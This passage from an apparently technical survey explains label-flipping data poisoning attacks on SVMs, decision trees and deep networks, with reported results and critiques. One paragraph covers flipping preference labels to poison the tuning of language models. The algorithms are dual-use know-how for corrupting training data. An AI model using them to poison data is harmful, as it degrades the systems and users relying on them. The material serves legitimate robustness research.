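The boundary has shifted slightly to the right, which lowers the new SVM's loss on flipped labels on the spam side. The two largest drops are now at 10 and 9, so ALFA undoes the flip at −10 and flips 9 instead. Retraining produces f(x) = −1, the SVM that lets all spam through. The next ranking again puts 10 and 9 on top, so the search stops. ALFA's objective has fallen from −4.9 to −7.5.

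The search can also stop too early. Suppose the email at 9 were at 6 instead, so that the spam scores mirror the legitimate ones. ALFA again starts by flipping 10 and −10, but now the boundary stays at 0 and the second ranking is the same as the first, so ALFA stops without causing any errors. Flipping 10 and 6 would again make the SVM call everything legitimate, and would score better on ALFA's objective, at −6.0 against −4.7. ALFA cannot reach this solution because it updates the flips and the classifier in turn, and would have to change both at once.

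Even the global minimum of ALFA's objective would not guarantee the highest clean error, because ALFA never measures the new SVM's loss on the correct labels. It assumes that a classifier that agrees with badly wrong labels will also be wrong about new examples. But the search is fast. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that it typically converges within 5 to 10 rounds, and that their unoptimised code took about 3 seconds on 300 examples, which is far too many for brute force.

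Chang et al. (2023) built Falfa, a faster variant of this kind of attack for tabular data that mix different types of features.

### Labels that can take any value

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also developed ALFA-CR, where CR stands for continuous relaxation. This method directly tries to increase the hinge loss on the correct labels. It lets each training label take any value in a range of real numbers, rather than only +1 or −1. The attacker can then calculate how a small change to each label would affect the loss, and move all the labels in the direction that increases it fastest.

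To compute that direction, the attacker has to know how a small change in the labels would change the trained SVM. Any trained SVM satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which sort the training examples into three groups. αᵢ is 0 for examples outside the margin and C for those inside it or on the wrong side. Only examples exactly on the edge of the margin can have a value in between. The sum of each αᵢ times its training label must also be zero. If a label changes so little that no example switches groups, the examples on the edge must stay on the edge, and the sum must stay zero. With m examples on the edge, this gives m + 1 linear equations for m + 1 unknowns, the changes in their αᵢ and in b. Solving them shows how the SVM would change, and the chain rule then gives the change in the loss on the correct labels.

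The attacker starts from the correct labels. In each iteration, he computes the gradient, moves the labels a small distance along it, clips any value outside the permitted range, and retrains the SVM. He records the best set of fractional labels so far. At regular intervals, he increases the number of real flips by one and flips the labels of the examples whose fractional labels have moved furthest from the correct ones. With a budget of 20 flips and 200 iterations, he adds one flip every ten iterations. He selects the whole set afresh each time, so an early flip can be dropped later.

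The equations limit the method because an example outside the margin has αᵢ = 0, so a tiny change to its label does not change the SVM. In the email example, the email at 10 has f(x) = 5. Changing its label from 1 to 0.9 lowers the product of label and prediction from 5 to 4.5, still far above the 1 needed to stay outside the margin. The gradient for this label is therefore zero, although a complete flip would add a loss of 6. At the start, the gradient can change only the labels of the two support vectors, at 2 and −2, and not the labels at 9 and 10, which do the damage when flipped together. Other labels can start to change only when retraining turns their examples into support vectors.

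Each gradient step of ALFA-CR requires training an SVM once and inverting a matrix with one row for each example on the edge of the margin. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that the attacker can save time by starting each training run from the previous solution, because the labels have changed only slightly.

### Growing sets of flips

The last method of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, correlated clusters, does not use gradients. It maintains a small population of flip sets, which they call clusters, and scores each one by training an SVM with those labels flipped and counting its mistakes against the correct training labels.

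Each cluster starts as one randomly chosen flip. For every cluster, the attacker tests a random selection of changes, each of which either flips one more label or restores one that the cluster has already flipped. He applies the most damaging change found across all clusters and adds the result as a new cluster. If the new cluster contains more than L flips, he reverses the flip whose removal leaves the most damage. He then tests random changes to the new cluster, deletes the worst cluster in the population, and repeats. At the end, he uses the most damaging set of flips he has seen.

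The method is greedy because it always takes the best change it has tested. But it measures each change after retraining with the flips already in the cluster, so it would detect that 9 works better with 10 than −10 does. Because it keeps several clusters, one poor early choice doesn't necessarily determine the result. It could still miss the attack on points 70 to 89 of the 100-point line, where no flip helps until nearly all the others have been made.

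Each test requires training a new SVM. The procedure tests each of the n possible changes to a new cluster with probability L/n, so it trains about L SVMs per iteration. With a budget of L = 20, a thousand iterations would take at least 20,000 trainings, compared with ten or so for ALFA. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that the correlated-clusters attack was especially effective against SVMs but took much more computing time, and that ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as much damage on some of the data sets.

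### Attacking an unknown learner

All of these methods assume that the attacker knows the victim is an SVM and knows its settings. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* and also allowed for attackers with aims other than lowering accuracy.

The attacker starts with a target classifier w*, the one he wants the victim to learn. A spammer who wants certain messages to get through can train w* on those messages with the labels he prefers. An attacker who wants the victim's classifier to fail in general trains w* on the whole data set with every label reversed. In either case, the attacker then looks for a set of at most L label flips that maximises the cosine between the victim's weight vector and w*.

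Maximising is correct here because w* is where the attacker wants the boundary to go. Reversing every label for an SVM produces exactly −w, so moving towards w* is the same as moving away from the clean classifier, which should have been the objective in Equation 27. Zhao and colleagues also include b in the weight vector, so their measure detects a sideways shift that ALFA-tilt would miss.

The attacker solves the problem approximately by projected gradient ascent (PGA). The flip indicators start at random values between 0 and 1. At each step, the attacker moves them along the gradient, then adjusts them so that each stays between 0 and 1 and their sum stays within the budget. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest values, retrains the classifier, and repeats.

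PGA's gradient is a rougher approximation than ALFA-CR's. A linear SVM's weight vector is w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so if the αᵢ stayed fixed, w would change by αᵢxᵢ per unit change in label i. PGA uses this value and ignores how the αᵢ change with the labels. Each step therefore takes little computation, and the same approach works for logistic regression and the least-squares SVM, which use different loss functions. But the gradient is again zero for any example with αᵢ = 0, so the outcome can depend heavily on the random start. Zhao and colleagues ran every attack 50 times and kept the best result. In their comparison, PGA outperformed ALFA, and it scaled much better to large data sets because ALFA's two optimisation problems grow with the number of examples.

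An attacker who does not know the victim's learning algorithm can compute the flips for a substitute algorithm and hope they also work on the victim's. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed attacks on five substitutes: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. They tried each attack, with 30% of the labels flipped, on those five and on three other kinds of classifier.

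Attacks computed on linear models also worked well against other classifiers. On Spambase, a standard set of emails, flips chosen for a linear SVM reduced its accuracy to 45% and that of an RBF SVM to 55%. Flips chosen for the RBF SVM reduced its own accuracy to 54% but left the linear SVM at 83%. The gap was larger on the Skin data set, where flips that reduced the RBF SVM to 38% left the linear SVM at 94%. Flips chosen for an RBF SVM probably carry over less well because its boundary can bend around a small group of flipped examples, which a straight boundary cannot do. Flips that tilt a straight boundary have to shift the balance of labels over a wide area, and that affects most classifiers.

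These figures are weak evidence of accuracy on unseen data, because Zhao and colleagues tested their availability attacks on the training examples, with the labels restored. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, had an accuracy between 69% and 71% in 14 of the 15 cases, whichever attack they used. A classifier that memorised the training labels would score exactly 70% on this test when 30% of them are wrong, no matter which labels the attacker flipped. Although the setting is called "black-box", the attacker sees the entire training set, and only the learning algorithm is hidden from him.

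The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What the attacker optimises | How he searches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting heuristic | Test error in 2011, the turn of the boundary in ALFA-tilt | Scores examples with the help of a random classifier, keeps the best trial | One SVM per trial |
| ALFA | Labels that look wrong to the old SVM and right to the new one | Alternates between choosing flips and training | Usually 5 to 10 rounds, each with one linear and one quadratic program |
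| ALFA-CR | Hinge loss on the correct labels | Gradient steps on fractional labels | One SVM and one matrix inversion per step |
| Correlated clusters | Mistakes on the correct labels | Grows and prunes a population of flip sets | About L SVMs per iteration |
| PGA | Similarity to a target classifier | Approximate gradient steps from random starts | One classifier per step, repeated for each start |

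### Choosing flips during training

More recent work studies learners that train in many small steps, such as neural networks. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021) had already used gradients to choose flips against a range of two-class models. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, go further and let the attacker choose new flips in every round of training. The attacker controls the labels of some examples in each round, can read the model's current parameters, and tries to turn the next update as far as possible from the direction that honest labels would give.

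For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, they prove that a greedy choice solves this one-step problem exactly. Each example contributes (pⱼ − Tⱼ)x to the gradient for class j, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of that class and Tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A flip changes only the T values, so changing a label from class a to class c adds x to the gradient for a and subtracts x from the gradient for c, whatever the model predicts and whatever other labels the attacker flips. If gₐ and g꜀ are the parts of the honest gradient for classes a and c, the flip's value to the attacker is g꜀·x − gₐ·x. For each example he controls, the attacker finds the new label with the highest value, and he then flips the examples that score highest.

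This is consistent with Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's warning about greedy flipping, because flips interfere with each other through retraining and a single gradient step involves no retraining. After the step, the attacker sees the new model and chooses again. Someone who hands over a labelled data set once, before training begins, can't do this. The proof covers only the current step, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave open which sequence of flips would do the most damage by the end of training.

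Their experiments separate the two quantities that determine the flip budget, the share of labels the attacker can change and the share of those he flips. In a batch of 1,000 examples, an attacker could make 50 flips by controlling 50 labels and flipping them all, or by controlling 500 and flipping the most harmful tenth. They found that, for the same number of flips, wider access was often more damaging. An attacker who has to flip every label he controls cannot choose among them, so his flips are close to random if chance decided which examples he received.

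*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies a related idea to tuning language models. In direct preference optimization, the training data are pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so a flip marks the worse answer as better. As in softmax regression, each flip changes the total gradient at a given set of parameters by a fixed vector. The attacker chooses target parameters for the model and computes the gradient there under the correct labels. He then looks for flips whose vectors add up to the opposite of that gradient. If they cancel it completely, the gradient at the target is zero, so training that reaches those parameters stays there.

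He builds this set one flip at a time. At each step he chooses the vector most closely aligned with the part of the gradient he has not yet cancelled and subtracts it, stopping when he runs out of flips or little of the gradient remains. The printed rule ranks vectors by the absolute value of their alignment, so it can select one that points the wrong way and makes the remainder larger. The budget may also be too small to reach the chosen target, so he tries targets at different strengths and computes a separate set of flips for each.

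## How much more damage chosen flips do than random ones

Experiments that compare random and chosen flips on support vector machines (SVMs) usually also test two simple rules, because an optimized attack is worth its computing time only if it does more damage than these rules. Both rules rank the training examples by distance from the boundary of an SVM trained on the correct labels. Nearest-first flips the L closest examples, and furthest-first flips the L most distant.

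In the eight-email example with two flips, nearest-first picks the emails at 2 and −2. Retraining gives f(x) = x/4, which halves the slope. The boundary stays at 0, so the filter still classifies all eight emails correctly. Furthest-first picks 10 and −10, the same pair as the greedy attacker, and moves the boundary only to 1.5. ALFA's pair, 9 and 10, makes the filter let all spam through.

### Four ways to flip, ten data sets

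In 2011 *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a correction to the kernel matrix as a defence. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared chosen flips with random ones. They began with artificial two-dimensional data whose classes either a straight line or a parabola could separate. They flipped 20 of the 100 training labels and tested on 800 new points.

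The 20 random flips hardly changed the error, but 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on the linear pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the parabolic one. Nearest-first did the least damage, which the researchers attributed to the SVM's tolerance for margin violations. They also tested ALFA on the corrected SVM from 2011, which withstood random flips but was still badly damaged by chosen ones.

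In the main experiment, they used ten public data sets from the LIBSVM website. They trained on 100, 200 or 300 examples and tested on 800, with equal numbers from both classes in every set. For each strategy, they measured the share of labels that had to be wrong for the clean test error to reach 50%, averaged over 60 repetitions. A lower share means a more efficient attack. The table gives results for five of the data sets at 200 training examples, along with averages over all ten.

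| Kernel | Data set | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | acoustic | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Linear | connect-4 | 40.1% | 73.7% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| Linear | covtype | 37.0% | 74.4% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Linear | dna | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Linear | satimage | 45.4% | 70.3% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| Linear | average of ten | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
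| RBF | acoustic | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| RBF | connect-4 | 18.5% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| RBF | covtype | 6.6% | 55.8% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| RBF | dna | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| RBF | satimage | 41.8% | 68.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| RBF | average of ten | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

With an RBF kernel, random flipping needed more flips than ALFA to do the same damage, from 1.9 times as many on satimage to 3.5 times as many on connect-4. On covtype, a dataset of forest cover records, 13 random flips did as much damage as four or five chosen ones. With a linear kernel, the ratio ranged from about 1.0 on dna to 2.4 on acoustic.

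In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's table, ALFA needed the fewest flips with the RBF kernel in all 30 combinations of data set and training size. With the linear kernel, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA in 12 of the 30 combinations and the same number in two, so their claim that ALFA flips fewer labels than the other strategies with both kernels is too strong. At 200 examples, furthest-first needed fewer flips on four of the ten data sets, and the two strategies' averages are almost identical. An attacker could apparently get nearly all the benefit of choosing flips against a linear SVM by training once and sorting the examples.

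On dna with a linear kernel and 200 examples, random flipping needed the smallest share of flipped labels. One possible reason is that dna has many features (124 in a later version of the experiment) for so few examples. A linear classifier can then fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones, so it may matter less which labels the attacker flips.

Nearest-first needed more flips than random flipping in all 60 cases. On letter, another of the ten datasets, nearest-first had to flip 83% of the labels before a linear SVM did no better than guessing, because the correct labels far from the boundary kept it roughly in place. Honest annotators tend to make mistakes on the hard cases, and for these SVMs such mistakes do less harm than the same number spread evenly.

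### How the gap changes with the size of the training set

With an RBF kernel, the share of labels the attacker needs to flip rises as the training set grows. On covtype, ALFA needed 1.4% of the labels at 100 examples, 2.2% at 200 and 3.9% at 300, which is an increase from one or two flips to about twelve. Between 100 and 300 examples, the share rose on nine of the ten data sets and stayed roughly level on satimage. It was still rising at 300 examples, so an attacker would probably need a larger share to do the same damage to an RBF SVM trained on thousands.

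Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe the required share of flipped labels as roughly stable with a linear kernel, so the number of flips grows in proportion to the data. On some data sets the share fell as the data grew. ALFA needed to flip 32.2% of the labels on satimage at 100 examples and 22.3% at 300, and on ijcnn1 the share fell from 25.4% to 17.6%.

The advantage of choosing which labels to flip also grew with the number of examples. Between 100 and 300 examples, the ratio of random flips to ALFA's flips increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of kernel and data set. On ijcnn1 with a linear kernel, it rose from 1.3 to 2.2. The theory of random noise predicts something like this, because more data protects a learner only against random flips. But the range from 100 to 300 is too narrow to show whether the ratio levels off.

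### What an error of 50% means

The RBF results on covtype are less alarming than they look because the classifier was probably already poor before the attack. In the plots of error against the number of flips, the axes for covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1 begin at 35%, so the RBF SVM probably misclassified more than a third of the test examples with no flips. The attacker could add at most 15 percentage points of error. The axes for dna and satimage begin at zero and the one for gisette at 10%. On these three datasets, where the attacker could add much more error, ALFA needed to flip between 17% and 22% of the labels, the largest shares in the RBF half of the table.

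An SVM that gives every input the same label also reaches exactly 50% on a balanced test set, and very few flips can cause this when the kernel is too narrow for the data. Suppose a filter learns from 100 spam and 100 legitimate emails, with C = 1 and an RBF kernel so narrow that any two different emails have a similarity close to zero. Every training email then gets α = 1, the constant b is 0, and the prediction for a new email depends on a sum of tiny kernel values, which may still have the right sign more often than not.

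Now the attacker flips two spam labels, which leaves 98 emails labeled spam and 102 labeled legitimate. The αᵢyᵢ must still add up to zero, so α stays at 1 for the 98 and falls to 98/102 for the 102. The constant becomes b = 98/102 − 1, or about −0.04. Any new email whose kernel values add up to less than 0.04 counts as legitimate. If every new email falls below that threshold, the error is 50%.

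Random flips also disturb the balance, but less efficiently. Of 13 random flips, about the number needed on covtype, an average of three more land in one class than in the other. An attacker can flip four or five examples from the same class. This may explain the covtype result, though Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give a more general explanation. They suggest that the RBF kernel spreads the examples thinly over an infinite-dimensional space, so that a single flip changes the boundary a good deal.

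The experiment also kept C at 1 for every data set and both kernels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later tuned C by cross-validation, and their best values ranged from 0.0078 on dna to 4 on ijcnn1 and seismic for a linear SVM, and from 1 to 64 for an RBF SVM. They used more training examples, so their values may not carry over exactly, but the values suggest that C = 1 was a poor choice for several of the earlier classifiers. Where C was too high, the SVM fitted wrong labels more closely than a well-tuned one would have.

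On a9a, connect-4 and letter with an RBF kernel, large numbers of furthest-first flips pushed the error above 50%, while ALFA's error stayed at 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert count this in ALFA's favour, because reversing the answers of a classifier with 60% error gives one with 40% error. They are right that a classifier with 60% error retains more information than one with 50% error, but it is worse for a user who doesn't know about the attack and so won't reverse its answers.

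### Tuned SVMs and a fixed budget

The follow-up by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues removes some of these doubts. They used five LIBSVM data sets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), with 500 training and 500 test examples each, and tuned C and the width of the RBF kernel for each set. They fixed the share of flipped labels and measured the error, rather than counting how many flips it takes to ruin the classifier.

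With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimized attacks brought the error close to 50% on most of the data sets, while furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters did the most damage overall and came close to 50% on dna and seismic with an RBF kernel. These summary figures do not hold in every case. Furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs, as it had in 2012, but poorly against RBF ones.

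The difference between kernels makes sense because a well-tuned RBF SVM can bend its boundary around a distant flipped example and confine the damage to a region with few other examples.

Earlier work had recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF, to make SVMs robust against corrupted data. The bound limits the effect of a single example with extreme features. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that this doesn't help against label flips, which leave the features unchanged. A flexible boundary may even help the attacker, since well-placed flips can bend it.

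They also repeated the test on artificial data, with 200 training points and 20 flips. On points separable by a parabola, correlated clusters raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. ALFA-CR and ALFA-tilt beat ALFA on the linear pattern but not on the parabolic one, so no single method gives a reliable estimate of the worst case. All four attacks are approximations, and the most damaging set of flips could do more harm than any of them.

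The increase to 21.75% is close to the limit of 22.5%, which is the clean error of 2.5% plus twice the 10% flip rate. Zhao and colleagues report a similar match on W8a, a data set of 10,000 examples, where PGA cut a linear SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. The resulting error of 70% equals the original 10% plus twice 30%. They measured accuracy on the training examples with the correct labels restored, which is also the measure the limit applies to. The agreement may be partly luck, because the limit holds for a learner that minimises mistakes, while an SVM minimises hinge loss. W8a is fifty times as large as the 2012 training sets of 200, so the damage isn't confined to tiny samples, at least for linear SVMs.

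The random baselines in these later experiments do more damage than typical random errors would. For the artificial data, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues drew ten random sets of flips and kept the most damaging one. Zhao and colleagues kept the most damaging of 50. The true gap between random and chosen flips is therefore somewhat wider than their comparisons suggest.

The optimized attack, however, assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set. An attacker who knows only part of it would have to estimate the boundary from that part, and his flips would probably do more damage than random ones but less than optimized ones.

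### Logistic regression and random forests

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three common classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. They describe label flipping as an attack, but they selected the images to mislabel uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label, so their results measure resistance to random flips.

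| Data set | Classifier | Accuracy, no flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
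| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

At a flip rate of 20%, the two linear models lost 5 to 7 percentage points and the random forest lost less than one. A random forest trains many decision trees (here 100), each on a different random part of the data, and combines their votes. Trees trained without a given wrong label will often outvote a tree that learned it.

Small differences in the table mean little. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed throughout, and with 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about one point. Noise of that size is enough to explain why the linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%.

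Having ten classes also makes random flips milder. When 20% of sneaker images get a random wrong label, each of the nine wrong labels goes to only about 2.2% of all sneaker images, while 80% keep the correct one. With two classes, the full 20% would get the same wrong label. This experiment doesn't test an attack that gives all the flipped sneakers the same wrong label.

Khan and Abusaqer caution that their result does not show that random forests are robust to poisoning in general, and other evidence supports this caution. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) flipped labels in four data sets and found that a forest lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. The loss varied a good deal between data sets, most of all at the highest share, 35%.

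Single decision trees are vulnerable to chosen flips. A tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and training picks the questions that best separate the labels. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack that tries every flip, keeps the one that lowers accuracy most, and repeats this until it reaches the allowed number of flips. A single flip seldom changes the question at the top of the tree, so the attacker usually needs to retrain only one branch. On Spambase, this reduced the running time from almost seven hours to just over three.

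They measured damage by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. With 10% of the labels flipped, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.58 on Wine, from 0.97 to 0.72 on Breast-Cancer, from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase and from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2. A rule that picked flips without knowledge of the learner lowered the Musk2 score only to 0.49.

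Even this attack missed more damaging sets of flips. A faster version, which uses the first harmful flip it finds in each round, reduced the score on Musk2 to 0.34.

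## Deep networks trained on randomly relabelled images

A deep network computes its prediction in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which usually lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Such a network often has far more weights than training examples, so it can fit labels that a straight boundary or a single threshold cannot.

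In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten, then trained four networks on the result. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

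| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks reproduced almost every random label, but on new images they were no more accurate than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took at most a few times longer than with the true labels. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for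 random guessing.

These runs used no regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Adding it made little difference to how well the networks fitted random labels. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the small Inception and the larger MLP still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, although AlexNet failed to converge. With random cropping, which varies each image slightly every time the network sees it, Inception still reached 99.9% training accuracy after longer training. On ImageNet, weight decay together with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered training accuracy only from 95.2% to 91.2%. With the true labels, however, the full set of techniques raised ImageNet test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%.

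Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d features. Their construction first turns each image into a single number and sorts the images by it. It then gives each image its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that image's number and stays on for all later ones. The first unit's weight sets the output for the first image, and each later unit's weight corrects the output for its own image without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has about twelve times as many.

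When labels are flipped at random and the learner has a short list of candidate classifiers, the lowest disagreement rate between a candidate and the labels is an estimate of the flip rate η. A network that can fit any labels has a disagreement rate of zero whatever η is, so the learner can no longer use this rate to detect flipped labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the same puzzle in terms of generalization: training error is low with both the original and random labels, but test error is low with the original labels and high with the random ones.

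A network that memorizes all its training labels misclassifies exactly the L training images whose labels the attacker flipped, regardless of how they were chosen. This matters if the same inputs recur in use, as copies of a newsletter do. On new images, random and chosen flips can have very different effects.

### Fitting wrong labels while learning from right ones

This experiment, with fully random labels, can't show what a network does when some of the labels are right. When every label is random there is nothing to learn, so no method can expect a test accuracy above 10%. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks, reads too much into the experiment when it concludes that deep networks don't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones and are therefore highly susceptible to label flipping.

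Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly randomized labels. With probability p, they replaced each CIFAR-10 label with one drawn at random from all ten classes, including the correct one. At p = 0.5, half the labels are left alone and a tenth of the redrawn ones are correct, so 55% are correct and η is 0.45. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every p. Clean test error rose steadily with p and reached 90%, which is chance level, only when all the labels were random. Fitting some wrong labels therefore did not destroy everything else the networks learned.

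More recent accounts mostly take this narrower view. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the result shows that knowing which functions an architecture can fit is usually not enough to predict its test error, not that deep networks cannot generalize. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that deep networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalize, and gives a simple polynomial as an example. Zhang and colleagues had their own example, an unregularized kernel method that matched every correct MNIST training label exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits.

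Still, the steady rise in error needs explaining, because at η = 0.45 the correct label is far more common than any other. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image would be wrong 45% of the time, even if that image always belonged to the right class. A classifier that takes a vote among the 25 most similar images would almost always be right if those images also belonged to the right class, because about 14 would have the correct label and only one or two would have any particular wrong one. A network that has memorized its training set probably behaves like something between these two classifiers.

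### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied when during training wrong labels reduce accuracy. They trained an MLP on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels.

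The size of the gradients may explain this. With p = 0.5, about 2,750 of the 5,000 cat images in CIFAR-10's training set are labelled "cat", and about 250 have each of the nine other labels. The correctly labelled cats push the weights in a common direction, while the others push in nine different ones, so the network first learns to recognise cats. Once it classifies them confidently, the correctly labelled images add little to the loss and hardly move the weights, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from the mislabelled ones. Since those images look like other cats, the network can fit them only by using details peculiar to each one.

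Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of held-out images whose predicted class changed when their pixels were altered slightly. Consistent with this account, the share rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise, which means that the boundary was bending around individual images. They also found that regularization slowed memorization, with dropout the most effective. This qualifies the result of Zhang and colleagues more than it contradicts it, since a network may eventually memorize random labels under dropout but take much longer to do so.

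Methods that keep only examples with a low loss early in training rely on this order, and Zhang, Song and colleagues designed BadLabel to defeat them.

Work since 2025 mostly confirms that networks fit correctly labelled examples before randomly mislabelled ones, but shows that this order depends on how the network is trained. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves the order for a two-layer convolutional network on simplified data. The network first fits all the clean examples and ignores the mislabelled ones, then memorizes the mislabelled ones too and generalizes less well.

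The later stage is not always harmful. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on additions, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums (5485 in this example), although they had never seen those answers in training. They then learned the wrong answers but still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums. Addition follows an exact rule, so a model can perhaps store exceptions separately more easily than an image classifier can.

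*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones when each step used the whole training set instead of a small batch. This happened both on arithmetic tasks and on MNIST. The proposed explanation is that a mislabelled example can produce a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. Learning patterns before noise is therefore common in ordinary training but not universal.

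Memorization also requires the wrong labels to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues noted that their networks began to fit the random labels after several passes because each image kept its label throughout. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) instead flipped a small share of labels at random and redrew the flips at every step. They studied data in which the useful signal is weak compared with irrelevant detail in the inputs. A simple network trained on such data in the ordinary way memorizes the detail, which drives its training loss to nearly zero but leaves its test error at 24% or more. When the flips are redrawn at every step, the network can't memorize the detail, so it learns the signal and its test error becomes very small. When an attacker corrupts a stored data set, the flipped labels are the same on every pass.

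### Eleven correct labels against ten wrong ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many random labels a network can tolerate by adding randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every clean one, a convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% test accuracy with ten random labels per clean one.

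Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST figure. A hundred labels drawn at random from ten classes include about ten for each class. Adding the clean label gives the correct class about 11 labels out of 101, while each wrong class has about ten. So about 89% of the labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the most common. The usual training loss rewards a network for matching these frequencies on average. A network that does so gives the correct class a probability of about 10.9% and every other class about 9.9%, and it predicts the correct class because that has the highest probability.

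In general, suppose there are K classes and a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the K − 1 wrong ones. The correct label has a share of 1 − η and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The correct one is ahead as long as

η < (K − 1)/K.

This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that, with enough data, certain deep networks reach the lowest possible error under such noise at any rate below the limit.

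Above the limit the ranking reverses, as it does with two classes. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gave every MNIST training image a label drawn from the nine wrong ones. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. A network can score that badly only by learning which answer to avoid, so these labels still carried information about the true class. Zhang and colleagues' fully random labels carry none, because they are correct exactly as often as expected by chance.

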